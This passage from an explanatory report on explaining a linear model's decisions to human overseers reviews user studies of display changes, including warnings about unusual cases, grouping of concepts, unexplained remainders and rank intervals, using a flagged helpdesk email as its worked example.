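*Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) measured people's understanding as well as their opinions. Text led to better understanding than a graph, but neither differed significantly from a SHAP-style chart on this measure, even though people rated the chart the least usable.

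None of these studies compared a number such as "5.0" with a phrase such as "strong reason to flag". Using words instead of numbers could easily make the example worse. "Flagged mainly because it mentions a password" is fluent and accurate, but it leaves out the −4.8, just as a list of only the top contribution does.

### Changes to the display

Several changes would restore information that rankings lose. Only some have been through experiments with people, and fewer have improved anything beyond ratings.

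| Change | Example | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| warn about unusual cases | "this combination is rare" | better correction of model errors |
| ask for a judgement first | decide before opening the list | suggestive, from one experiment |
| let people edit concepts | set "routine wording" to zero | better accuracy on birds among those who edited, no gain on emails |
| group related items | one line for password and wording | higher ratings from clinicians |
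| show the unexplained part | "not covered by named concepts: −0.6" | ratings only |
| state the comparison | "compared with messages just below the threshold" | no direct test |
| show signs and the total | 5.0 − 4.8 + 0.3 = 0.5 | no test of this change alone |
| give rank intervals | ranks 1–2, 1–2 and 3 | no direct test |

The warning about unusual cases has the best support, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments were strange because they had chosen them. A working system would need to detect unusual cases automatically, and people might learn to ignore the warnings if false alarms were frequent. The evidence for asking people to judge first is weaker. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer reduced participants' ability to correct the model's errors. But that experiment also changed which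 earlier guess people could see when they gave their final answer, so either change could explain the result.

Grouping can hide contributions that cancel, as it did with near-duplicate concepts, and it can also change which reason comes first. If a designer combined "mentions a password" (+5.0) with "routine wording" (−4.8), their sum of 0.2 would rank below "external recipient" at 0.3, and the overseer would see a minor concept as the main reason. A better line would show both contributions, as in "password and wording: +0.2 (5.0 − 4.8)". The existing test, in *CHiRPE* (2026), doesn't address this risk. Clinicians rated symptom-level charts above charts of individual words, and rated symptom charts with a written summary highest. Symptoms mean more to clinicians than single words do, which may explain the ratings better than any benefit of grouping correlated items.

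People seem willing to accept an unexplained part if it is small. *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021) describes a survey in which people rated several additive models. They found a model with six named contributions and an unexplained remainder of 10% of the prediction slightly easier to understand than a fully explained linear model with 14 features. Ratings fell when the remainder was 40%. But even a small remainder can change the outcome. An unexplained contribution of −0.6 in the helpdesk message would be tiny beside the 5.0, but it would lower the score to −0.1, and the message would get through. The display should therefore show the remainder next to both the total and the largest items.

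Stating the comparison group takes almost no effort, and without it a centred contribution is ambiguous. It is unclear whether people would use the information. Few of Kaur and colleagues' participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, even after a tutorial explaining them. A test could give two groups of people the same list, name the comparison for only one group, and ask both what would have to change for a different decision.

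An analyst can get rank intervals by refitting the model to resampled data. They would show that the order of the first two concepts is uncertain and that the third is clearly last. But an overseer might take "ranks 1–2" to mean that the software's calculation was uncertain, and so doubt the only part of the display that is exact. The interval describes what other fits might have produced. For a decision by a fixed linear head, 5.0 was the largest contribution.
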